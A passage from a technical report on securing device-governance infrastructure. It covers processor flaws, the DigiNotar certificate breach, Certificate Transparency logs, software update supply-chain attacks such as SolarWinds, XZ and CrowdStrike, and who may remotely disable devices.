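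But a small chip can't run an operating system or train an AI model. It can report which monitoring software the main processor loaded, but not guarantee what happens to it afterwards. If an attacker used the StackWarp flaw to take over a protected virtual machine, for example, a fingerprint recorded at start-up would still match the approved software. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) traces the flaw to a different speed feature, one that handles a program's temporary data.

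How much these flaws matter also depends on the attacker. A company evading the rules on its own machines benefits from the flaws only if they let it read secrets that the hardware hides from the owner. An outsider trying to steal secrets needs to run code on the device. That is easy on phones and laptops, which routinely run code from web pages, and harder on an AI server that only one company uses. Extending governance to every device would therefore expose it to many more attacks by outsiders.

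The authority's own computers need protection too. VMScape lets a rented virtual machine read data from its host machine, and its discoverers used it to expose disk-encryption keys. At 32 bytes a second, it can copy a 48-byte signing key in a second and a half once the attacker has found the key. The authority should never keep a signing key in the memory of a computer that also runs strangers' programs.

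### Tests for an assessor

An assessor who listed suppliers and parts in 2017 would have counted Intel, AMD and Arm as independent. The list should therefore include techniques as well:

| Shared technique | Flaw it led to | Makers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's next step | Spectre | Intel, AMD, Arm |
| Isolating predictions but not the history behind them | Branch History Injection | Intel, Arm |
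| Clearing or isolating predictions before use | Interrupt injection | Intel, AMD |
| Memory encryption that repeats ciphertexts | TEE.fail | Intel, AMD |

The maker should state which of these techniques each chip uses and which secrets the affected circuits handle. Public specifications won't be enough because, according to Arm's *Spectre-BHB*, the Arm architecture does not describe the prediction mechanisms, and different chips can implement them differently. MIT News reports that a newer Intel protection worked on one generation of the company's chips and failed on another, so the assessor should run the published attacks on every chip model in the fleet.

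For each technique, the assessor should ask whether the maker can repair a flaw with microcode, firmware or an operating-system patch, or only with a new chip. The answer may differ between products with the same design. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в CPU AMD Zen 2, позволяющая повысить привилегии* describes a 2026 flaw that AMD had fixed in Zen 2 desktop chips but left to operating-system workarounds on Zen 2 servers. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, some of which had no repair yet.

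Repairs need testing too. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes an Intel command that was meant to erase all of a processor's indirect jump predictions but left some in place because of faulty microcode. GRIS's *hyperbleed* (2023) found that a Linux protection still left programs exposed in some cases on machines rented from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Installing a patch may also not be enough to activate it. Google's customers had to stop and start their virtual machines to activate the November updates, because an ordinary reboot didn't work.

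Finally, the assessor should measure how the device performs with each technique turned off. Lipp and colleagues said disabling out-of-order execution entirely would have a "devastating" effect on performance, but designers can do without some other features. Hyperthreading, for example, lets one processor core run two programs at once, and one of StackWarp's discoverers advised operators to consider temporarily disabling it for their most sensitive virtual machines.

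The tests should run the device's real workload, since the same defences on Zen 4 had a performance overhead of 33% in one set of tests and 114% in another. The results show whether the authority could order a feature turned off while it waits for a repair. An office computer might run at half speed for a month without much harm, but a car's collision-avoidance system slowed that much might react too late.

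## Detecting false certificates: DigiNotar and public logs

Even a flawless processor will carry out a forged order that has a valid signature. Someone then has to notice the forgery, and the history of website certificates shows how hard that can be.

A website identifies itself to browsers with a certificate, which a company called a certificate authority signs after checking that the applicant controls the site's name. Every browser or operating system has a list of certificate authorities it accepts, and any authority on the list can sign for any website. Even if a bank buys its certificates from a careful authority, browsers will also accept a certificate in the bank's name from a careless one on the list.

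Adding certificate authorities therefore makes every website less safe, because each one, unlike an extra chip design, gives attackers another way to impersonate any site. Suppose a browser accepts 100 authorities and intruders have a 1% chance of breaching each one in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

In October 2026 the weakest certificate authority was eMudhra, an Indian company. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered the private keys of eight of its intermediate certificates in less than a second on a laptop. Anyone who holds such a key can sign other certificates. The keys should have been random 384-bit numbers, but all were smaller than 256 and one was the number 4. According to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight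 Certificate Authorities*, a faulty script produced a weak set of keys alongside the strong set during a key ceremony, and the wrong set was used because the labels were similar. For almost 18 months, anyone who tried small numbers could have signed a certificate for any website. eMudhra says it has found no evidence that anybody did.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder did forge certificates, at the Dutch company DigiNotar. It sold website certificates, certificates for legally binding signatures, and certificates for Dutch government services. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, investigated the break-in for the security company Fox-IT and reconstructed these steps:

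1. On 17 June the intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers, at least one of which had a known software flaw.
2. By 1 July the intruder had worked through the office network to the eight servers that issued certificates. These had no direct internet connection, but the firewall allowed many exceptions, and the intruder tunnelled through other compromised machines.
3. On 10 July, after failed attempts since 2 July, the intruder issued the first false certificate.
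4. On 19 July staff repaired a broken routine test that compared issued certificates with the office records, and it revealed the forgeries.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module. Staff had to activate each key with a smart card, but the company had no record of when they had done so. Some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required their keys to be active, so the intruder could use those keys too.

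DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found and believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed one that was valid for every address ending in google.com. It also failed to report the attack promptly to its customers or the government, the first fault listed in *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Someone used the missed certificate to intercept Google traffic in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user there posted on a Google forum that Chrome was blocking the site. Google had built an extra check for its own certificates into Chrome, so the browser rejected this otherwise valid certificate. Few other website owners could put such a check into a browser.

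Browsers often check with a certificate authority whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's records of these checks contained 298,140 internet addresses that had received the false Google certificate, 95% of them in Iran. This count is only a rough estimate of the number of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never made these checks. The attackers may have read the victims' traffic and collected their passwords.

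### Forced revocation across a country

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar had stored its logs on servers that the intruder controlled and had tampered with them. On 1 September DigiNotar began answering "revoked" for any serial number missing from its office records. But the intruder may have been able to give a false certificate the same serial number as a genuine one, which would have defeated this measure. The only safe course was therefore to reject everything DigiNotar had signed.

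On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most of the browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. The government also took control of DigiNotar and warned residents that they could no longer trust the national digital identity system, according to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*.

Replacing the certificates took longer. DigiNotar's customers included ministries, notaries and lawyers, and its government and legal-signature certificates were not revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the government had declared them untrustworthy. Microsoft delayed blocking the certificates in the Netherlands by about a week at the government's request. The tax service added other safeguards, accepted the remaining risk, and was still using DigiNotar certificates after 1 November, by which time the company had been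 bankrupt for six weeks.

The Dutch government could make exceptions and buy replacements from other certificate authorities. The example fleet's authority, with its single key, could do neither.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Only DigiNotar had a list of what it had signed, so Google could not look for false certificates in its own name. Certificate Transparency, a system introduced after the DigiNotar case, puts certificates in public logs that anyone can read. Operators may add entries to a log but never change or remove them. The system works as follows:

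1. Before issuing a certificate, the certificate authority sends its contents to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a receipt showing that its operator has accepted the entry.
3. The certificate authority puts the timestamps into the certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it has enough valid timestamps. Chrome's policy requires two for certificates lasting up to 180 days and three for longer ones, from at least two different operators.
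5. Monitors, which are programs that read every new entry, alert website owners to certificates in their names.

Nobody has to take the operator's word for what the log contains, because the log is a Merkle tree. Suppose it has eight certificates. The operator calculates a 32-byte fingerprint, or hash, of each one and calls these *h*1 to *h*8. Hashing neighbours together gives *h*12 = H(*h*1, *h*2), *h*34 = H(*h*3, *h*4) and so on. Hashing those pairs gives *h*1234 and *h*5678, and one more step gives a single hash, the root:

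root = H(*h*1234, *h*5678)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. Changing any certificate would change the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For the third certificate, the operator supplies *h*4, *h*12 and *h*5678. The person checking the proof calculates *h*3 from the certificate, combines it with *h*4 to get *h*34, then combines that with *h*12 to get *h*1234, and finally with *h*5678. If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the log.

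A log with eight entries needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with about a billion entries (2^30) therefore needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the entries instead would take about 34 GB.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the root, *h*1234, when the log had four certificates. When the log has eight, the operator supplies *h*5678. The monitor combines it with the saved *h*1234 and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had deleted or altered one of the first four certificates, the result would not match. Proofs for other log sizes can need a few more hashes.

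### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A public log can reveal a false certificate only after it has been issued, and only if someone checks the log. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission and recorded them in the public logs.

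The first public notice came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Two days later, Zhang (2025) told Mozilla's security mailing list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid.

Cloudflare operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about unauthorized certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company admits that this monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses. Cloudflare also had not turned on alerts for all its own domains. Its staff could not keep up with the volume of legitimate certificates, and they misjudged the first two reports from outsiders.

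Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence of misuse. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not accept Fina's certificates by default, but Microsoft did. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require log timestamps, so they could have accepted the certificates even if Fina had never logged them.

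Logs helped more in September 2026, after attackers hijacked the internet registries of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa and used them to obtain certificates for Google and YouTube addresses. Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks* reports that the first of these certificates appeared in the logs on 22 September and that all twelve known certificates had been revoked by 1 October. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that a search of the logs eventually identified 32 unauthorised certificates from the hijacks.

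The logs contained no website certificates signed with eMudhra's weak keys. This is good evidence that nobody used such certificates to deceive Chrome users, because Chrome would have rejected an unlogged certificate, but it is little evidence about other software. Helme points out that most programs other than browsers, including common tools for downloading and updating software, check neither logs nor revocation by default. An attacker who forged a certificate to deceive one of those programs would have had no reason to log it.

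### New rules in 2025 and 2026

More browsers now check for timestamps. Firefox has required them on desktop computers since February 2025, according to *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025). Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025) announced the same rule for phones that November, though an unconfirmed bug report, *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, described a test site that still loaded without timestamps.

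Chrome's rules required certificate authorities to log every website certificate from 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert (2026), one of the largest certificate authorities. Previously, they could issue unlogged certificates if the customer didn't mind browsers rejecting them. The rule would not have bound Fina, because Chrome never accepted it as a certificate authority.

The logs have a new design. The old ones answered each request from a database, and monitors reading billions of entries overloaded them, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. Operators limited requests, which slowed detection. The old logs also had up to 24 hours to add a certificate after returning a timestamp for it. The new logs publish their entries in plain files of 256 entries each, which are easy to copy and serve. Chrome began accepting them in March 2025 and allows them a delay of at most one minute,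 according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025).

*Static Certificate Transparency*, from the certificate search service MerkleMap, criticizes the new design because users can no longer send a log one hash and ask for its proof. They have to download files and work out the proof themselves, which is easy for a monitor but awkward for a small device. A planned type of quantum-safe certificate would combine the certificate and its log entry.

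### Logging firmware, licences and shutdown commands

Several software makers already use similar logs. Since 2019, the tools for the Go programming language have by default checked newly downloaded packages against a public log of fingerprints. Sigstore, an open-source project, runs a log in which developers record the signatures on their releases. Google logs the firmware for its Pixel phones so owners can look up their own copy. Apple goes further with Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests on remote servers. An iPhone sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches software in a public log.

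A governed device could apply Apple's rule to the orders it receives and refuse any firmware, licence or shutdown command unless it comes with proof that the command is in a public log. The authority would sign the order, log it, and send it to the device with the inclusion proof and the signed root. The device would check both signatures and recalculate the root.

A thief with the signing key would then have to publish every forged licence or corrupt the log as well. The authority could find forgeries by comparing the log with its own records, as DigiNotar's repaired test did, without relying on reports from the devices.

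The log's size is manageable. The example fleet needs about 52 billion licences a year, so an inclusion proof would have 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes. At 500 bytes per licence, a year's entries would take up 26 TB. SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, already keeps a 51 TB database of log contents, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*.

Publishing the licences in full would reveal which devices are active and perhaps how many chips a company runs. The authority could log only a hash of each licence, with a random number mixed in to prevent guessing. It could still spot forgeries, but outsiders could no longer check whether it was treating owners fairly. Firmware and shutdown commands affect many people, so everyone should be able to read them.

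Late detection is a bigger problem for commands than for certificates. The false Google certificate did its damage over weeks, while a forged shutdown command could stop a billion devices in minutes. Devices could wait a set time, such as three days, after an update appears in the log before installing it, which would give monitors time to object. They would also need a way to receive objections, signed with a different key from the stolen one. An emergency shutdown would be useless if it were delayed this long, so a log could reveal a forged shutdown command only after devices had obeyed it.

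### False copies and offline devices

A dishonest log operator could show the target device a version of the log that contains a forged command, and show the monitors a version without it. Each version would have a valid root and valid proofs. The device and the monitors could discover the deception by comparing roots, but an attacker who controls the device's only connection can prevent the comparison.

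Web browsers have a similar weakness. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* explains that log operators acting together could sign timestamps for a certificate and then hide it. The remedy is to check whether the logs contain the certificates that browsers encounter. This works for browsers because many are online and can report the certificates they receive.

Offline devices need evidence they can check alone. Independent organisations called witnesses can each verify the log's consistency proofs and sign the new root. If the device requires signatures from five of eight witnesses, an attacker has to deceive or corrupt five organisations as well as the log. Sigsum, an open-source logging project, already uses witnesses, and devices can check its proofs offline. Five P-384 signatures would add 480 bytes to the example fleet's proof. The whole package would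 still fit in a large QR code, so the owner of an offline machine could fetch a licence with a phone. But the device could not check whether the authority had since cancelled the licence.

Old devices also need a current list of trusted logs. According to Chrome's policy, the browser receives a new list every day and stops requiring log timestamps if its copy is more than 70 days old. This is sensible for a browser, which might otherwise reject legitimate websites after the logs change. But if a governed device followed the same rule, its owner could block updates to the list for more than 70 days and then use a forged licence that no log contains.

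A device that never relaxed the requirement could refuse genuine orders. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt gave six and a half months' notice before closing its old logs (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*), and a car could easily be in storage for longer. Even up-to-date devices can have trouble, because makers approve logs at different times. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes certificates that worked in Chrome but not on Apple devices, because Apple did not yet accept the logs they relied on.

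Logging also means that a log outage could stop the fleet. Chrome expects each log to be available 99% of the time (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*), which permits more than three and a half days of downtime a year. If the example fleet relied on one log, a one-day outage would stop as many devices as a day without the signing key. The authority could prevent this by letting devices accept entries from any of several logs, but an attacker could then choose the weakest one.

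## Sending updates without exposing every device

Estonia's identity cards, AMD's processors and the browsers that blocked DigiNotar all needed updates to recover. The authority behind a shared root of trust will also need a way to send updates, because otherwise every new flaw would remain unfixed until owners replaced the hardware. But a bad update sent the same way could damage every device. The authority therefore has to limit who can send updates and how many devices a bad one can reach before someone stops it.

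### From source code to device

An update usually goes through five steps:

1. Developers write the source code, the human-readable form of a program, and keep it in a shared repository.
2. A build server translates the source code into a program that devices can run.
3. The maker tests the program and signs it.
4. Update servers publish the program, along with a small file that names the newest version.
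5. The device reads the small file, downloads the program, checks it and installs it.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the program since step 3, but says nothing about what happened before then.

| Case | Where it went wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Probably source code, then the update server | Attackers added a backdoor and used it to spread NotPetya |
| ASUS, 2018 | Signing and distribution | ASUS servers offered an altered program with a genuine signature |
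| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build | Attackers inserted code while the build server was working |
| XZ, 2024 | Source code and release archives | Someone with a trusted developer's access added a backdoor |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Testing | The company sent out a faulty file by mistake |
| AOMEI, 2026 | Update server | Attackers changed the file that tells devices what to download |

### NotPetya

About 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the accounting program M.E.Doc. On 27 June 2017 attackers used its update system to spread NotPetya, malware that encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand. Even victims who paid were very unlikely to recover their files. The attack caused billions of dollars of damage.

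The security company ESET (2017) found a backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates released in April, May and June of that year. ESET thought the attackers must have had the source code. The backdoor collected each company's official registration number, so the attackers could tell whose computer they had reached. It sent this information to M.E.Doc's own server as part of the program's normal update checks, which made the traffic look harmless.

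Cisco Talos (2017), the research arm of the network company Cisco, investigated at M.E.Doc's offices. The attackers had used an administrator's stolen credentials to log in to the update server and redirect its traffic to a machine they controlled. This lasted three hours and 20 minutes, and Talos saw no new organisations infected outside that period. Ukrainian police confirmed that more than 2,000 companies were affected.

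An ordinary update may have spoiled an earlier attack. On 18 May, three days after the second backdoored update, the attackers sent out different ransomware but infected few machines. According to ESET, the attackers didn't expect M.E.Doc to release a clean version on 17 May, and most users had already installed it.

### ASUS and SolarWinds

In 2018 attackers put a backdoor into the program that updates ASUS computers. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that the altered program had a genuine ASUS signature and came from ASUS's official servers, which helps explain why nobody noticed for months. More than 57,000 Kaspersky customers had installed it, and Kaspersky thought the total might exceed a million. But the attackers were looking for very few of these computers, which the malware identified using a list of just over 600 network addresses found in the samples.

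SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Attackers planted a tool on the build system that inserted a backdoor into each new version. They didn't change Orion's source code, so inspecting it would not have revealed the backdoor. SolarWinds says the attackers tested the method in October 2019, after at least nine months inside the company, and put the backdoor into versions released between March and June 2020.

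Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. The US government counted nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies among the targets, according to SecurityWeek.

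In both cases the attackers could have harmed far more machines than they did. They were apparently spying, which gave them good reason to leave most machines alone. An attacker who wanted to disable a governed fleet would not have that reason.

### XZ

XZ is a free compression program that many versions of Linux include. In early 2024 someone with a developer's access added a backdoor to it. The backdoor interfered with SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and probably would have let the attacker into those servers.

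The attacker hid most of the malicious code as compressed test files in the public repository. The instructions for activating it were only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributors use to build their own versions. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two bad releases to late February and 9 March.

Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins on his test machines were using too much processing power. With the backdoor installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He reported the backdoor to a security mailing list on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Most distributors had not yet adopted the new versions, and those that had were mostly using them in pre-release systems. The usual delay between test and stable versions of Linux had, in effect, worked as a staged release.

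Better protection for the signing key probably would not have helped. Freund thought the developer behind the changes was more likely involved than hacked, and Liguori (2024) replied on the same list that this person clearly had the key.

### AOMEI

Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on the update servers of AOMEI, which makes a backup program for Windows. They restored the originals after five to ten minutes each time, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026). Any copy of the program that checked for instructions during those minutes could receive a backdoor. An hourly check of the servers would have had at most a one-in-six chance of catching each change.

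The program compared each download with a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file. But the checksum came from the same server, so the attackers supplied one that matched their malware. Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram (2026) report in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* that the program never verified who had written its instructions. They work for the software company ManageEngine, which warned AOMEI on 7 June after its security product recorded suspicious activity at two customers.

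AOMEI first suggested that someone had tampered with the files in transit. Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* that the attackers struck at least twice more, and that AOMEI confirmed the tampering on 20 October but had not yet identified or notified infected customers. The public logs described earlier would have recorded each altered file, provided the program rejected any file that was not logged.

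### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs partly inside the Windows kernel. The company released new program code in stages, starting with its own machines, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the small data files that describe new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

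On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released one of these files, called Channel File 291. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

1. In February, CrowdStrike had defined a new type of data with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values.
2. All the tests, and the first four sets of data sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never looked for the missing value.
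3. The July file required a particular value in that field. CrowdStrike's checking tool assumed that 21 values would be available and approved the file.
4. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a 21st value beyond the end of the list. Nothing in the code prevented this, and the error crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new data type in March with a different file. Loading the July file on one ordinary Windows machine would probably have revealed the fault.

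The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but the others still had it on their disks. Falcon's kernel component loads early in start-up, so many of them crashed again before they could fetch the corrected file. Someone had to start each of these in recovery mode and delete the bad file. If the disk was encrypted, they often had to find its recovery key first.

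More than 97% of CrowdStrike's usual number of Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed machines were repaired.

### Separate keys and expiry dates

Some update systems still don't use signatures. In August 2026, attackers diverted internet traffic meant for the makers of Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual servers. Xakep's *BGP-атака позволила распространить вредоносные обновления Virtualizor* (2026) reports that they obtained a valid website certificate for the diverted address and offered a malicious update, which servers installed because Virtualizor did not check update signatures. One hosting company checked 34 machines and found five compromised.

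A single signing key would have stopped that attack, but anyone who stole the key could do everything its owner could. The Update Framework, an open design that grew out of a 2010 paper by Justin Samuel and three colleagues, divides the work between four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Typical location of the key | Typical expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all the roles | Offline, split among several people | A year |
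| Targets | The size and hash of every permitted file | Offline | Months |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | Online or offline | A week |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | Online | A day |

A device looking for an update proceeds as follows:

1. It fetches any newer root list. Enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones must have signed it.
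2. It fetches the timestamp and rejects it if it has expired or is older than the last one the device accepted.
3. It fetches the snapshot and checks it against the timestamp.
4. It fetches the targets list and checks its version number against the snapshot.
5. It downloads the update and compares its size and hash with those in the targets list.

An intruder on the update server might steal the timestamp and snapshot keys, because the server needs them every day. With these keys, the intruder could hide new updates from devices, but would also need the targets key to make devices install a new program. AOMEI's attackers would have failed at the fifth step, because their checksum would not have matched one signed with an offline key.

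The expiry dates limit how long an attacker can withhold updates. Someone who controls a device's internet connection could keep sending it last month's files, all with valid signatures, so that it never receives a repair. If timestamps expire after a day, the device will detect this within a day, though it needs a clock that the attacker can't turn back.

None of this would have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the company would have approved the malicious program itself.

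### Reproducible builds

To catch tampering during the build, several people can build the same program separately and compare the results. Two builds of the same source code normally differ slightly because the tools record details such as the time and the folder name. To remove these differences and make the build reproducible, developers fix the version of every tool, replace the time with a standard value and put files in a fixed order. Everyone who starts with the same source code then gets an identical program, and therefore the same hash.

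The authority for the example fleet could require three organisations to build each update, and sign it only if the hashes of their builds match. If an intruder has an independent 5% chance of controlling each builder, the chance of controlling all three is one in 8,000. The builders should use different compilers where possible during their checks, since a corrupted shared compiler would insert the same malicious code in all three builds. SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate credentials and compares the results.

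Comparing builds also reveals files that someone replaces later. In October 2026 attackers used a developer's account to replace the finished files in five releases of a tool from the French cloud company OVHcloud. Customers who built the tool from source were unaffected, according to Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026).

But if the source code is malicious, all the builders will reproduce the same backdoor. With XZ, three builders who started from the release archive would have produced matching results. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions, but someone would still have had to ask why they were there.

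### Staged release and automatic return

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a few devices, waits to see how they behave, and then sends it to a larger group. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases these data files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

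The first stage can be smaller than 1% of the fleet. Nearly every machine that loaded the file would have crashed, so sending it to 100 machines would have been enough to reveal the problem. The example fleet might start with 1,000 devices, then 100,000, then 10 million, and then the full billion. If a fault affects one device in 10,000, the first stage has about a 10% chance of including an affected device, but the second will almost certainly include several. The stages should cover every model, since a random thousand devices could easily miss a rare medical device.

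Crashed devices can't report that they have crashed, so the maker should continue the rollout only after the updated devices have restarted and checked in. It should count any device that doesn't check in as failed.

Automatic return deals with the devices that fail anyway. The device keeps two copies of its software:

1. It runs the old copy while it writes the new one to a separate storage area.
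2. After checking the signature, the boot code starts the new copy on trial and counts the attempt.
3. If the new copy starts properly and can reach the update server, the device marks it as good.
4. If it crashes or freezes, a timer restarts the device. After three failures, the boot code goes back to the old copy.

CrowdStrike's customers would not have had to visit each machine if Falcon had handled its data files this way. The software being replaced must not be able to interfere with the part that makes the decision. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in January 2026 attackers used the update system of the antivirus program eScan to install malware that blocked further updates. The maker could not then repair those machines through its usual updates.

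Automatic return to the old firmware conflicts with the protection, described earlier, that stops owners from reinstalling old versions with known flaws. A device can have both if it allows a return only during the trial and permanently blocks the old version once the new one has passed. An owner who wants to keep a flaw could still make every trial fail, for example by cutting the power. If the flaw is serious, verifiers would then have to reject the old version's attestations, as they do after a breach.

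### Code that waits

Staged release catches faults that appear quickly, but an attacker can write code that behaves normally until every stage is complete. The last M.E.Doc backdoor was in place for five days before the attackers used it to spread NotPetya. If the example fleet finished each release in a week, malware set to start on the tenth day would be on all one billion devices before any of them failed.

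Malware that targets specific computers is also hard to catch. If ASUS had a million affected users and had first sent the altered program to 1% of them, about six of those 10,000 computers would have been on the attackers' list. The AOMEI malware stopped if it found certain security products or could not determine the machine's location, so testers would have seen nothing on many of their machines.

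Keeping some devices on an older version helps a little. If a tenth of the fleet stayed a month behind, malware that activated ten days after an update was released would miss 100 million devices. Those devices would also lack the latest month of fixes, and an attacker could set the malware to activate after they had updated too.

A thief with the signing keys can skip the stages if only the update server enforces them. In November 2026 an attacker uploaded fake updates for cPGuard, a security program for web servers. Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) reports that some 2,950 servers installed them over about 70 minutes and ran the malicious code with full administrator rights. The attacker went from the first probe to the fake update in about ten hours.

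Devices can enforce the delay themselves, as with the waiting period suggested earlier for logged updates. Each device could calculate its own wait, of up to seven days, from its serial number and the update's hash. If installations had been spread over a week this way, the cPGuard attack would have reached about 20 servers in its first 70 minutes. A similar attack on the example fleet would still reach about seven million devices in that time, so someone would need to notice it quickly.

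### When a known flaw cannot wait

Slow releases leave devices exposed to flaws that attackers already know about. Publishing a repair can make this worse, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what changed and attack devices still waiting for the update. CrowdStrike sent its data files quickly for a similar reason, since they help Falcon recognise new kinds of attack.

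Delaying an update can lose more devices than an occasional bad update would. Suppose attackers take over 0.1% of the example fleet's unrepaired devices each day. A three-day delay for the whole fleet would lose three million devices. If one update in 10,000 disables every device, releasing immediately would lose an average of 100,000 devices per update. On these invented figures, a three-day delay is a bad choice, but a three-hour delay would lose about 125,000 devices, roughly the same as releasing immediately.

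However, the average doesn't reflect how much harder it is to recover when a billion devices fail at once. Owners can replace or repair 125,000 devices, but nobody has a billion spares, and hospitals and repair shops would lose their own computers too. A delay of a few hours is therefore worthwhile even for an urgent fix. It would have been long enough to stop CrowdStrike's file, which crashed machines almost immediately. Routine updates can take a week or more.

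The maker can sometimes reduce the danger in the meantime by switching off the vulnerable feature. That instruction should go through the same short test, since CrowdStrike's faulty file was only configuration data. Devices that enforce their own waiting time would also need a way to recognise an urgent update. The authority should require devices to check for signatures from additional offline keys before accepting one, because otherwise a thief could label every forged update urgent.

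## Deciding who may switch devices off

A bad update can disable devices by accident, but many makers, dealers and network operators can also disable them on purpose. Nobody sent a command in the last case below, but the test showed how much access a maker can have without using it.

| Case | Who acted | Channel | What stopped | Could the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen iPhones, since 2013 | The owner | Apple's activation servers | Phones that a thief had erased | Yes, with a password |
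| Cars in Austin, Texas, 2010 | A dealer's former employee | The dealer's immobiliser system | More than 100 cars | No, only the dealer could |
| Viasat modems, 2022 | An intruder | The operator's management network | Tens of thousands of modems | Rarely without the operator's help |
| Deere machines from Melitopol, 2022 | Probably the dealer or Deere | The machines' remote link | Stolen farm machinery | The thieves apparently could not |
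| Newag trains, 2022 | Code already on board | None needed | Trains serviced by a rival workshop | Only after hiring outside experts |
| Deye solar inverters, 2024 | The maker | Apparently the inverters' internet link | An unknown number of inverters | Not without the supplier's help |
| Yutong bus in Norway, 2025 | Nobody (a test) | Mobile network | Nothing | Yes, by disconnecting the bus |

### Locks that owners control

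Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. When an owner turns on Apple's phone-finding feature, Apple's servers link the phone to the owner's account. A thief can erase the phone, but it will not work again until it contacts those servers and is activated with the owner's password.

Officials reported that over the next twelve months, iPhone thefts fell 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, and thefts of all smartphones fell by about half in London. Better policing might explain part of this, but Apple's lock probably deterred thieves too. New York's attorney general found that robberies of Apple devices fell 19% in the first five months of 2014, while thefts of Samsung phones, which had no comparable lock for most of that time, rose more than 40%.

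Locking stolen phones now deters thieves less than it once did. London's police recorded about 81,000 stolen phones in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Thieves can sell a locked phone for parts, send it abroad or trick its owner into unlocking it.

Owners' control also limits what an attacker can do. In 2014 someone locked iPhones in Australia, apparently with stolen passwords, and demanded ransoms. Each password gave access to only one person's devices, so the attacker needed a different one for every victim.

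### Locks that makers and dealers control

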